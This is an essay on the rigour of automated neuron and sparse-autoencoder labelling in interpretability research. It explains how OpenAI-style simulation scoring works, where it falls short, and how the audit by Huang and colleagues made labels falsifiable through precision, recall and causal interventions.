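# Do after-the-fact neuron analyses count as rigorous interpretability research, and what would a formal definition of an explanation require?

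## Neurons, text labels and the two complaints against them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The developers then have a program that works, but no explanation of how it works. Interpretability researchers try to provide one. One common method is to label each neuron, a small part of the network, with a short description of what activates it.

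That practice has drawn two complaints. One is that the people who score these texts have never defined what makes an explanation correct. The other is that describing a finished network is analysis, not research.

### Neurons, activations and labels

A neuron takes a list of numbers $h$ from earlier in the network, multiplies each by a weight from a list $w$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and passes the total through a fixed function $\sigma$, which often replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, is a single number called the neuron's activation on that input. This arithmetic hardly matters for labelling, and *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) treats a neuron simply as a function $f$ from inputs to numbers. In a language model, the input is text cut into tokens (words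 or pieces of words), and the neuron gives one number at each token.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a neuron whose activation is large and positive whenever the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise. Raising or lowering the activation shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. In a clear case like this, they would let a researcher conclude that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue. However, it is easy to skip the second half of the test, which is to change the activation and check how the output shifts.

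Real labels are messier. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, and published about 300,000 labels. One label is "days of the week". Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested that neuron on new sentences in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). It was active on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but inactive on "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries. It was also active somewhere in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, although that sentence mentions no day. We can't tell whether the label is wrong, roughly right or right enough without first deciding what it was supposed to do.

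### Why one neuron may respond to several things

Sometimes the problem is the neuron rather than the label. Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons in a layer by giving each concept a direction (a pattern across many neurons) instead of its own neuron. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if "blue" is the pattern (0.5, 0.87), "Tuesday" is (0.5, −0.87) and "closing bracket" is (−1, 0), ignoring any cut-off at zero. The first neuron then gives 0.5 for both blue and Tuesday, so someone who watches only that neuron will see it respond to a colour and a weekday and will struggle to label it. Watching both neurons is enough to tell the three concepts apart, provided that they seldom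 occur together, since the patterns add and the sums are easy to confuse. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions than neurons, most of them nearly at right angles to each other.

Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but finding them does not prove superposition. Barez and colleagues make this point, citing work in which neurons came to respond to several concepts even though the network had enough neurons to give each concept its own.

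If concepts are directions, the sensible thing is to look for directions. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network which researchers train on the activations of the first. It turns the list of activations $h$ from one layer into a much longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$. Training minimises

$$\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

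The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of $z$, which favours solutions with few nonzero entries, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Each entry of $z$ has its own column in the table $D$. That column is a direction in the layer's activations, called a sparse-autoencoder feature, and the entry of $z$ is the feature's activation on the input. In the toy case, an ideal autoencoder would recover three separate features from the two neurons, one for blue, one for Tuesday and one for the bracket.

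Many features respond to one recognisable thing, where neurons respond to several. However, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists many drawbacks of the method. When researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an autoencoder that had 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features also depend on the autoencoder's training text. Autoencoders trained on general web-style text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had one. This counts against the hope that features are the network's own basic units.

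A feature comes out of the autoencoder as an unlabeled list of numbers. A person or a model still has to look at the inputs on which it is most active and write a label such as "days of the week". Yan and colleagues therefore treat neurons and features the same way mathematically, and any problem with neuron labels also applies to feature labels.

### The complaint about definitions

An automated pipeline writes a text label for a neuron, predicts the neuron's activations from the label, and scores how well the predictions match the real activations. The first complaint is that, although the score measures something, it is unclear why a high score should mean the label is correct.

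People who do this work make the complaint themselves. Huang and colleagues ask which criteria researchers should use to judge whether a natural-language explanation is faithful, meaning true to how the model works. They warn that without such criteria, researchers may adopt explanations that are intuitive and appealing but incorrect. The vagueness of ordinary language makes explanations harder to judge. More than 30% of the labels from Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". That could cover all Italian food, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. Until someone specifies which, a neuron's activity on "lasagne" can't count as evidence for or against the label.

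Yan and colleagues reach the same conclusion on mathematical grounds. Their field treats a concept as a text that people understand, such as "cat" or "shiny blue feather", and they observe that this "is not a formal mathematical definition". They illustrate the danger with an imagined chest X-ray model in which a neuron labelled "lung opacity" actually responds to markings specific to one hospital. A doctor who trusts the label may treat the patient wrongly.

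*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) repeats the complaint against a decade of labelling methods, arguing that they cannot establish whether a neuron really encodes the concept in its label. Barez and colleagues find no standard way to evaluate interpretability results. They think that researchers now tend to show how readable an explanation is and pay less attention to its faithfulness, which rewards persuasive explanations.

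A defender of the pipelines could answer that the score is the definition, so a label is correct to the degree that it predicts activations and no other criterion applies. This position is coherent, and it may be enough for someone sorting through 300,000 neurons to find a few worth a closer look. But it makes the test sentences and the scoring formula part of what "explanation" means, so the choice of both needs a defence.

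Researchers have proposed definitions of an explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, defines a mechanistic explanation as an account of which variables inside a network produce a behaviour, and by what causal route. The account must identify particular parts, show how they combine, predict what happens on new examples, and be testable by intervening on the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require among other things that explanations be causal and falsifiable. But according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the researchers who study networks' internal mechanisms still share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description". A bare label like "days of the week" would need much more work to meet either of the proposed standards.

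### The complaint about research, and three meanings of "post-hoc"

The second complaint is that labelling neurons only describes a finished network, which anyone with a copy can do. Like cataloguing a library, it may be useful and take skill, but it yields no new method, prediction or general law. Some researchers in the field come close to saying this themselves. Sharkey and colleagues warn that researchers who study only a few convenient models risk "merely making true statements about neural network structure". Computational linguists even put the word "analysis" in the name of the main-conference track they created for such work in 2020, "Interpretability and Analysis" (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024, *Mechanistic?*).

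Much of the complaint's force comes from the term "post-hoc" ("after the fact"). People use it for three different things, and only two of them are faults.

In machine learning, "post-hoc" mostly refers to when an explanation is produced. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) calls an explanation post-hoc if someone produces it after training, for a model that was not designed to be explained. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, such as a decision tree, whose architecture provides the explanation. Some researchers hold that only models of this kind can be explained at all. Madsen and colleagues find few cases where post-hoc explanations are consistently faithful, but they also find that several designs once advertised as interpretable turned out not to be. Labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL are post-hoc by this definition,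 which leaves open whether the labels are true.

Statisticians have a different worry, that the same data is used both to form a hypothesis and to support it. They call this HARKing, "hypothesizing after results known". *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) gives the standard illustration. If a test with a 5% false-alarm rate is run on 20 subsets of the data, on average one subset will look significant by luck alone. If the subsets are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A labeller does much the same thing by reading a neuron's strongest inputs, thinking of a phrase that fits them, and then offering those same inputs as evidence. Sharkey and colleagues say that treating hypotheses as conclusions has been common in interpretability research.

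There is still a respectable case for looking at the data first. *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (2025), which is about economics, argues that a theorist who learns from the data before theorizing can do better than one who theorizes without seeing it, as long as someone tests the theory on data collected afterwards. Neuron labels are easy to test this way because new sentences are readily available.

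The everyday meaning is a plausible story made up afterwards, and the worry is that it would have sounded just as good if it were false. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of BERT, an earlier language model, in which people looked at the inputs that most strongly activated a given direction and wrote down what it meant. Their answers changed dramatically depending on which collection of text the inputs came from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found that regions of its brain predicted social emotions. Several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. I think this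 is the most damaging of the three charges.

 A method that explains a random network as readily as a trained one gives no reason to believe either explanation.

Work can be post-hoc in one of these senses without being post-hoc in the others. Suppose a researcher guesses from one collection of text that a neuron responds to days of the week, writes the guess down, tests it on a different collection, and checks that the same procedure finds nothing similar in a network with random weights. This work is post-hoc only in its timing.

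### Questions for a definition

If someone takes the first complaint seriously and tries to define what would make "days of the week" a correct explanation, they would have to settle at least the following.

1. What is the thing to explain? It could be one neuron, a direction, or a group of parts working together, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers use the word "feature" for all of these. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, advise treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis in its own right. There is also a choice between explaining what makes the neuron active and explaining what its activity does to the rest of the network.

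2. What does the label mean? "Tuesday" is a day of the week. "Tues." probably is, "weekend" probably isn't, and Robinson Crusoe's companion Friday is anyone's guess.

3. On which inputs must the label hold? *From Approximation to Emergence* insists that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. A label might hold for newspaper articles and fail for computer code.

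4. By what measure is it correct? Missing "Thursday" and being active on a stray word about Philadelphia are different errors, and a definition has to weigh them against each other and fix how much error is too much.

5. Must it describe causes? A neuron may carry information about weekdays that the network never uses. Hu and colleagues add that even when an intervention shows that a part matters, the job it does can remain unclear.

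6. Must it be unique? "Days of the week" and "words about schedules" might pass the same test on the same sentences. The units themselves raise the problem too, since sparse autoencoders do not give a unique way of dividing up a network's activity.

7. What must it save? A printout of all the weights is perfectly accurate, and nobody would call it an explanation. Sharkey and colleagues describe a similar dead end for sparse autoencoders: make one large and sparse enough, and it finishes with a separate feature for every data point.

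## How an automated neuron-explanation pipeline works

People who build labelling pipelines have to settle most of these questions when they write the code, though they seldom write down their answers. Many later pipelines copy the choices a team at OpenAI made in 2023.

### Labels for image models

The practice began with image models. Network Dissection, a 2017 method, starts from a fixed list of visual concepts that people have marked in a set of images. It gives each neuron the concept that best overlaps the regions where the neuron is active, so a concept missing from the list can never become a label. MILAN, from 2022, writes free text instead. Given the image regions $E$ that activate a neuron, it looks for the description $d$ with the highest pointwise mutual information,

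$$\log \frac{p(d \mid E)}{p(d)} .$$

A description gains from fitting these regions and loses from being something one could write about almost any picture.

Researchers mostly checked such labels against the images that activated the neuron most. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) objects that those images account for a very small portion of a neuron's activations. OpenAI's pipeline used a harder test, checking how well a label predicted the neuron's activation on each token of new text.

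### OpenAI's pipeline, step by step

Bills and colleagues wanted to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the subject model. They used GPT-4 both as the explainer, which writes a label for each neuron, and as the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activations from that label.

The pipeline first collects inputs. Atkinson and Feucht explain in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), that the team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and used the 20 that activated the neuron most. These texts led to better labels than random ones did.

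Next, GPT-4 writes the label from a handful of the texts that activate the neuron most strongly. It reads each text as a list of tokens with their activations beside them. The team first set negative activations to zero and rescaled the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the OpenAI data, reports that showing more than the top five texts hardly raised the scores, and that adding texts with weaker activations lowered them.

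In the third step the simulator receives the label and a new text, without the activations. Choi, Huang and colleagues describe the calculation in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), their account of a later pipeline. For each token the simulator gives a probability $p(k)$ to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the simulated activation is the weighted average

$$s = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k \, p(k).$$

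The last step compares the simulated activations $s_i$ with the real ones $a_i$ by their Pearson correlation, which is the simulation score:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}} .$$

Suppose the test text is "Shops close Sunday but open Monday", and GPT-4 has proposed two labels for the neuron. The numbers in this example are made up.

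| Word | Real activation | Predicted from "days of the week" | Predicted from "shop opening hours" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| close | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Sunday | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| but | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| open | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Monday | 4 | 9 | 6 |

The real activations average 2 and the first set of predictions averages 3. The formula gives $72 / \sqrt{56 \times 108}$, or about 0.93, for "days of the week" and $12 / \sqrt{56 \times 30}$, or about 0.29, for the other label. The winning label scores this high even though the neuron is twice as active on Sunday as on Monday and the simulator predicts the same activation for both. Its score would be the same if the simulator had predicted 1 for both days instead of 9, because correlation does not depend on the overall scale.

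In practice, a score pools tokens from several texts. Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random texts may contain no activations to predict. The team therefore also reported scores on a mix of top-activating and random texts, which can inflate the scores of labels that are too broad.

Correlation was the cheap option. The more demanding measure, which the team called ablation scoring, puts the simulated activations into GPT-2 XL in place of the real ones and records how much the model's output changes:

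$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]} .$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's next-token probabilities on text $x$, $n$ is the neuron's activation, $s(x)$ is the simulated activation and $\mu$ is the neuron's average. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A score of 1 means the predictions can replace the neuron without changing the output, and 0 means they do no better than holding the neuron at its average. This score takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. Ablation scoring gives more weight to prediction errors that change the output, but even it doesn't test whether the label describes what the neuron does to the output.

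### Low scores and stated limits

Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 labels, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, and *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports an average score of 0.15. Scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger subject models. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that the "vast majority" of the labels score poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons are "not very interesting".

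The team had some success changing the unit instead of the label. They started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to better fit the simulator's predictions, and repeated the cycle. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average on the mix of top and random texts, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This result is expected if concepts are directions, but the scores are high partly because the procedure fits each direction to its label.

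OpenAI acknowledges that high-scoring labels explain a neuron's behaviour only as a function of the input text. They don't describe the neuron's effect on later layers or the mechanism that activates it. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might cause later layers to capitalise the next word, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and the label "full stops" fits both. OpenAI concludes that even a high-scoring label could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because such labels are "simply describing a correlation". Huang and colleagues later found serious errors even among the top-scoring labels. Some neurons may also have no short description, either because they are polysemantic or because they respond to a single thing that people have no word for.

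### The definition that the procedure implies

If the simulation score is the standard, an explanation is whatever text lets the simulator predict the neuron's activations. Choi and colleagues state their goal in nearly these terms. They want a description $h$ of a neuron $\phi$ from which a simulator $\sigma$ can predict $\phi$'s activations on inputs held back for testing. The best explanation is then

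$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; r\big(\sigma(\cdot \mid h), \, \phi\big).$$

A different simulator may give the highest score to a different explanation, and the formula doesn't require a person to understand $h$. If a string of nonsense syllables made GPT-4 predict a neuron perfectly, it would count as a perfect explanation. Because of this possibility, Bills and colleagues checked that people also preferred the explanations that scored well. The risk was small in their case because nobody had trained GPT-4 to raise the score.

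It is larger when the score becomes a training target. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Claude model together at Anthropic, which develops Claude. One copy turns a whole layer's activations at a single token into a paragraph of text, and the other reconstructs the activations from that paragraph. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), defines an explanation as good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The team prevented this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries. Paraphrasing the finished explanations or translating them into French then reduced accuracy only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in their plain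 meaning.

The explanations still contain falsehoods. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the model's input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of such inventions, which stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved, so a readable explanation can score well and still be partly untrue.

A simulator can also fail to score labels that an engineer could read. The simulator that Choi and colleagues built could not at first score labels that mentioned the special markers a chat model uses to separate messages, because its tokenizer turned the written name of a marker back into the marker itself. Some of those labels may have been right.

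One fix is to require that a label predict activations through its ordinary meaning, not its exact wording. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) reworded labels for sparse-autoencoder features and scored them again. Stable differences between features accounted for 86% of the variance in simulation scores in one model and 93% in another, so the wording made little difference. This is good evidence that ordinary labels don't rely on a code hidden in their exact wording. Feldhus and Kopf raise a separate worry in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), which this test doesn't address. The simulator is itself an opaque model, and a high score may owe more to its skill at spotting patterns than to the label. Given a vague label such as "legal language", a good simulator may correctly guess which words in a contract will activate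 a neuron, even when a person with the same label could not.

### More candidates, cheaper tests

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce applied the 2023 recipe to all 458,752 neurons of the same type in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at under five cents each. Their main change was to generate 25 candidate labels per neuron and keep the one with the highest simulation score. This can work very well. For one neuron, the label "mentions of stability, reliability, or questions about the quality of something" scored only 0.08, though a person choosing by plausibility might well have picked it. The highest-scoring label listed the word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", and scored 0.86.

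The automated labels had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for labels by human experts. Under the definition of explanation this score implies, the automated labels explain neurons better. However, they had already been selected by simulation score, so the comparison favours them.

Other researchers applied the method to sparse-autoencoder features, which are so numerous that simulation takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), from the research group EleutherAI, replaces predicting a number for every token with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a model uses the label to predict whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. For the label "American football positions, specifically the tight end position",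 the model should answer yes when "tight end" is marked and no when "about" and "men" are marked.

These tests imply a looser definition of an explanation. A label passes the detection test if it separates passages where the feature is active from passages where it is not, even if it leaves out how active the feature is and on which word.

### Labels for what a unit does to the output

All these tests concern inputs. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue that a description should also cover how a unit affects the model's output. One of their examples is a feature that activates mainly on text about business and competition and pushes the output towards war. Neither the input pattern nor the output pattern is a good label alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

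They tried two ways of labelling the output side. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction $v_f$, after a normalising step, by the table $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its internal state into scores for words:

$$w = W_U \, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f).$$

A language model writes a label from a list of the tokens with the highest and lowest scores in $w$, which are the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses. TokenChange is the only one of these methods that intervenes on the running model. It turns the feature up while the model processes random texts, and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

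The pipeline then tests each label in two ways. In the input test, a model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passes if the first group has the higher average activation. In the output test, the subject model writes one text with the feature turned up and one with each of two random features turned up. A judge reads the label and picks which of the three texts came from the labeled feature, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

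Labels based on activating inputs did better on the input test, while VocabProj labels did better on the output test. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the input-based labels passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% for VocabProj labels. For one group of sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2, a small Google model, the input-based labels passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with about 57% for VocabProj labels. Labels that combined the sources generally did best on both tests.

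Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar in 41% of cases and had no clear relation in 13%. A pipeline that runs only one of the tests can therefore approve a label that misses the behavior the other test measures.

Output-based labelling also helped find inputs that activate "dead" features, which no text in the dataset activates. Using the output-side tokens and labels, the team activated 62% of the dead features they tried at one kind of location in Gemma-2, and 9% at another. Most of the successful inputs were just a start-of-text marker followed by a single token, so the result is better evidence for the token lists than for the sentences that a model wrote from them.

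### Pipelines in use in 2026

Much of the 2023 method is still in use. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, still tags labels with OpenAI's token-and-activation format. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) gives Gemini 3 Flash 32-token windows around a feature's strongest activations, with the activations still scaled from 0 to 10. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical pipeline that draws documents from across a feature's range of activation, asks for a label of 10 to 20 tokens, and then tests the label by simulation, where success still means predicting activations from the label alone.

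*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) labels features of a model that handles images and text, and measures the success of a label with an F1 score. F1 combines the share of examples fitting the label that activate the feature with the share of activating examples that fit the label. The explainer sees up to five examples, and its instructions include "be specific; no hedging". That instruction produces clear labels even when the evidence is unclear, so the scoring has to catch the mistakes.

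*SAEExplainer* (2026) tries to improve the model that writes the labels. It attributes invented and over-general labels to explainers' lack of feedback, so it trains its explainer on feedback from real activations. This brings back the worry about private codes, because the explainer is now trained on the measure used to judge its labels.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) presents a way to label features without images that activate them. The method gives an image-and-text model an empty image, increases one feature's activation, and prompts the model to describe the image. The label therefore describes an effect of the feature, but its accuracy depends on the model reporting that effect correctly.

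Agents go further and run their own experiments. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) keeps several rival labels for a feature. For each label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched prompts that should not, scores the results on seven measures and revises the label. A label succeeds if it ranks above its rivals on average. If labels with different meanings do about equally well, the agent reports them all and flags the feature as polysemantic. It can also test whether turning the feature up changes the output, but by default this doesn't affect the ranking.

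When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised the labels, a revised label beat the original for 79% of features. Chance could explain this result, because the agent makes up to four revisions, and if all five candidates were equally good, one of the four revisions would come first 80% of the time. Individual cases are more persuasive. One feature's original label was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but the agent's tests showed that the feature responded to informal French.

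Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, question whether every feature should count equally when label scores are averaged. In the autoencoders they examined, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The features with the largest shares of activation were also systematically harder to interpret. An autoencoder can therefore have a high average label score even if the labels are poor for the features that contribute most to its activation.

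Pipelines use different criteria for success, so their scores are hard to compare. Van der Ben and colleagues found that even a single type of score can be unstable within one pipeline. For sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores. The type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%, although such scores are often used to compare autoencoder types.

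## Turning a text label into a claim that can be false

No simulation score, however low, makes a label false. Huang and colleagues wanted a claim that could fail, so when they audited OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL, they started from what a label means and then chose their measurements. They tested two claims separately: that the neuron is active on exactly the inputs the label describes, and that the model uses the neuron's activity when it works with the labelled concept.

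### A label as a set of strings

A language model receives only text, so Huang and colleagues let the label "years between 2000 and 2003" stand for a set of strings rather than for four years. The set contains "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", along with "the year before 2002" and every other phrase that refers to one of those years. This set is the label's denotation, written $S(E)$ for a label $E$. It is infinite because a year can be described in endlessly many ways, so any real test has to use a finite sample.

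Even a label as simple as "between 2000 and 2003" needs clarifying, because English speakers differ on whether it includes 2000 and 2003. Huang and colleagues include both, and remark in a footnote that "the explanations often need their own explanations".

With the set in hand, the definition takes one line. Label $E$ explains neuron $a$ on a collection of test inputs $Q$ if, for every $q$ in $Q$,

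$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in S(E).$$

The claim can fail in two ways. In a Type I error, the string is in the set but the neuron is inactive, as when a neuron labelled with those four years does not activate on "2001". In a Type II error, the neuron is active on a string outside the set, such as "pizza".

One error would be enough to refute the claim as written, and every real label would fail. Huang and colleagues therefore measure how far each label falls short:

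$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\{q \in Q : q \in S(E),\ a(q) > 0\}|}{|\{q \in Q : q \in S(E)\}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\{q \in Q : q \in S(E),\ a(q) > 0\}|}{|\{q \in Q : a(q) > 0\}|}.$$

Type I errors lower precision and Type II errors lower recall. Suppose the test inputs are the four years, "pizza" and a price, and the neuron is active on "2000", "2002" and "pizza". The label covers four inputs and the neuron is active on two of them, so precision is 2/4, or 0.50. The neuron is active on three inputs and the label covers two of them, so recall is 2/3, or 0.67. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 0.57. The price doesn't affect any of these numbers. That is sensible, because most neurons are inactive on most text, and correctly predicting inactivity shouldn't raise a label's score.

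The definition does ignore how active the neuron is. A faint response to "pizza" counts as much against the label as a strong one.

### The observational audit

Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 OpenAI labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8, somewhat more than the figure in OpenAI's own summary, and drew 300 of them at random. To look for Type I errors, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and write a sentence around each one. To look for Type II errors, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, then asked GPT-3.5 whether the activating words fit the label. GPT-3.5 is poor at judging spelling because it processes tokens rather than letters, so they used a short program for the labels about spelling. They also checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and discarded the wrong and ambiguous ones.

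Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, for an F1 score of 0.56. On average, then, a neuron was inactive on about a third of the test sentences that should have activated it, and half of the inputs that did activate it were unrelated to its label. Randomly paired labels and neurons had an F1 score of zero, so the real labels do carry information. But the real labels tested were among the best-scoring 0.6% of all the labels.

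The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation scores. This is only weak evidence that the two measures disagree in general, because all 300 simulation scores lie between 0.8 and 1, and measures that agree well over their whole range can easily look unrelated within such a narrow band. But among these high-scoring labels, which a user would be most inclined to trust, a higher simulation score did not help identify the accurate ones.

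Some of the errors suggest a better label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after the word "on", and its Type I errors were days that did not come after "on". Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was about as active on "a major turning point" as on "a minor turning point". A label about the size of a change, whether small or large, would probably have been better. Huang and colleagues examined 100 labels with Type II errors and found at least six where the neuron responded to the opposite of the labelled concept.

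Most of the Type II errors were harder to repair. The neuron was active on inputs that were unrelated to the label but formed their own coherent group, as expected of a polysemantic neuron. GPT-4 may have described one of the neuron's concepts accurately and still lost half the recall.

Several neurons may jointly represent a concept, in which case no single neuron should be expected to match the label. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of several neurons' activations, to predict whether an input fits the label. The F1 score rose to 0.73 with 16 neurons that had similar labels, compared with 0.69 for 16 neurons chosen at random from the layer. A trained probe can apparently detect the concept from almost any 16 neurons, so the labels are hardly needed to find it when the probe uses that many.

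### How a half-wrong label can score perfectly

Huang and colleagues show that a label can have a simulation score above 0.8 but a precision of 0.5. In their example, the label is "year 2000 and 2001" but the neuron is active only on "2000", so the label is wrong for one of the two years it covers.

They describe the simulation score as using ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five drawn at random. The five strongest all contain "2000", and the label is right about those. The mistake will normally come to light only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. If a share $p$ of all texts contain "2001", the chance of that is

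$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p .$$

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of catching the error is about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the simulator correctly predicts activity on "2000" and none elsewhere, and the label can get a perfect score. A test would need about 700 random texts for an even chance of catching the error. Huang and colleagues' test catches it immediately because they draw half of the test strings for this label from "2001", however rare it is in ordinary text.

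Because "2001" is rare, the label's predictions on ordinary text are nearly always right, which may be all that some users need. But the label explicitly includes 2001 as well as 2000, so a user who wants to know what happens in the model when someone types "2001" would get the wrong answer from it, even with a perfect simulation score.

### Testing whether the model uses the neuron

A neuron can match its label exactly and still have no influence on what the model does with the concept. Huang and colleagues call this the difference between a concept the model encodes and one it uses, and observation alone cannot show which it is.

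An interchange intervention can test whether the model uses the information that a label assigns to a neuron. It involves running the model on one input while setting one part to the value it had on another. For example, we can record the neuron's activation on the prompt "The year after 2000 is", which the model should complete with 2001. We then run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replace that neuron's activation with the recorded one and let everything else proceed as usual. If the neuron carries the year to which the model adds one, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

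In general, let $s$ be the source input, which supplies the activation, and $b$ the base input, on which the model runs. Let $z$ be the activation of neuron $a$ at token position $t$ when the model processes $s$. Write $M(s)$ for everything the model computes on $s$, and $M_{a_t \leftarrow z}(b)$ for what it computes on $b$ with the neuron set to $z$. The function $\tau$ reads off the behaviour of interest, here the next word. The neuron is a causal mediator of the label's concept for this task if, for all $b$ and $s$ that fit the template,

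$$\tau\big(M_{a_t \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big).$$

*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives the usual argument for this kind of intervention. It sets a part only to values that the part takes on some input, whereas adding noise or setting the part to a constant may put the model in a state that no text would produce.

The claim is hard to refute outright because it is relative to a task. A neuron that plays no part in adding one to a year might still help work out someone's age. Huang and colleagues treat one successful task as strong evidence for a label and each failure as a reason to be less confident in it.

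They chose six concepts, which together cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's labels, and for each one wrote two tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do. The table gives one example per concept.

| Concept | Share of all labels | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert miles to kilometres |
| Verbs | 9% | Put "play" into the past tense |
| Locations | 4% | Name the capital of Canada |
| Names of people | 1% | Continue a sentence about Alice with "she" |
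| Time expressions | 0.3% | Name the day after Wednesday |
| Plurals | 0.1% | Refer back to "the cats" with "they" |

For each task, they made 256 pairs of base and source inputs and counted how often the intervention produced the source's answer. They ranked the neurons in a layer by the simulation score of the relevant labels, then swapped many at once, from the top 1% up to the whole layer. For comparison, they also chose neurons at random, and by how strongly each neuron's activation correlated with the concept's words in the test inputs.

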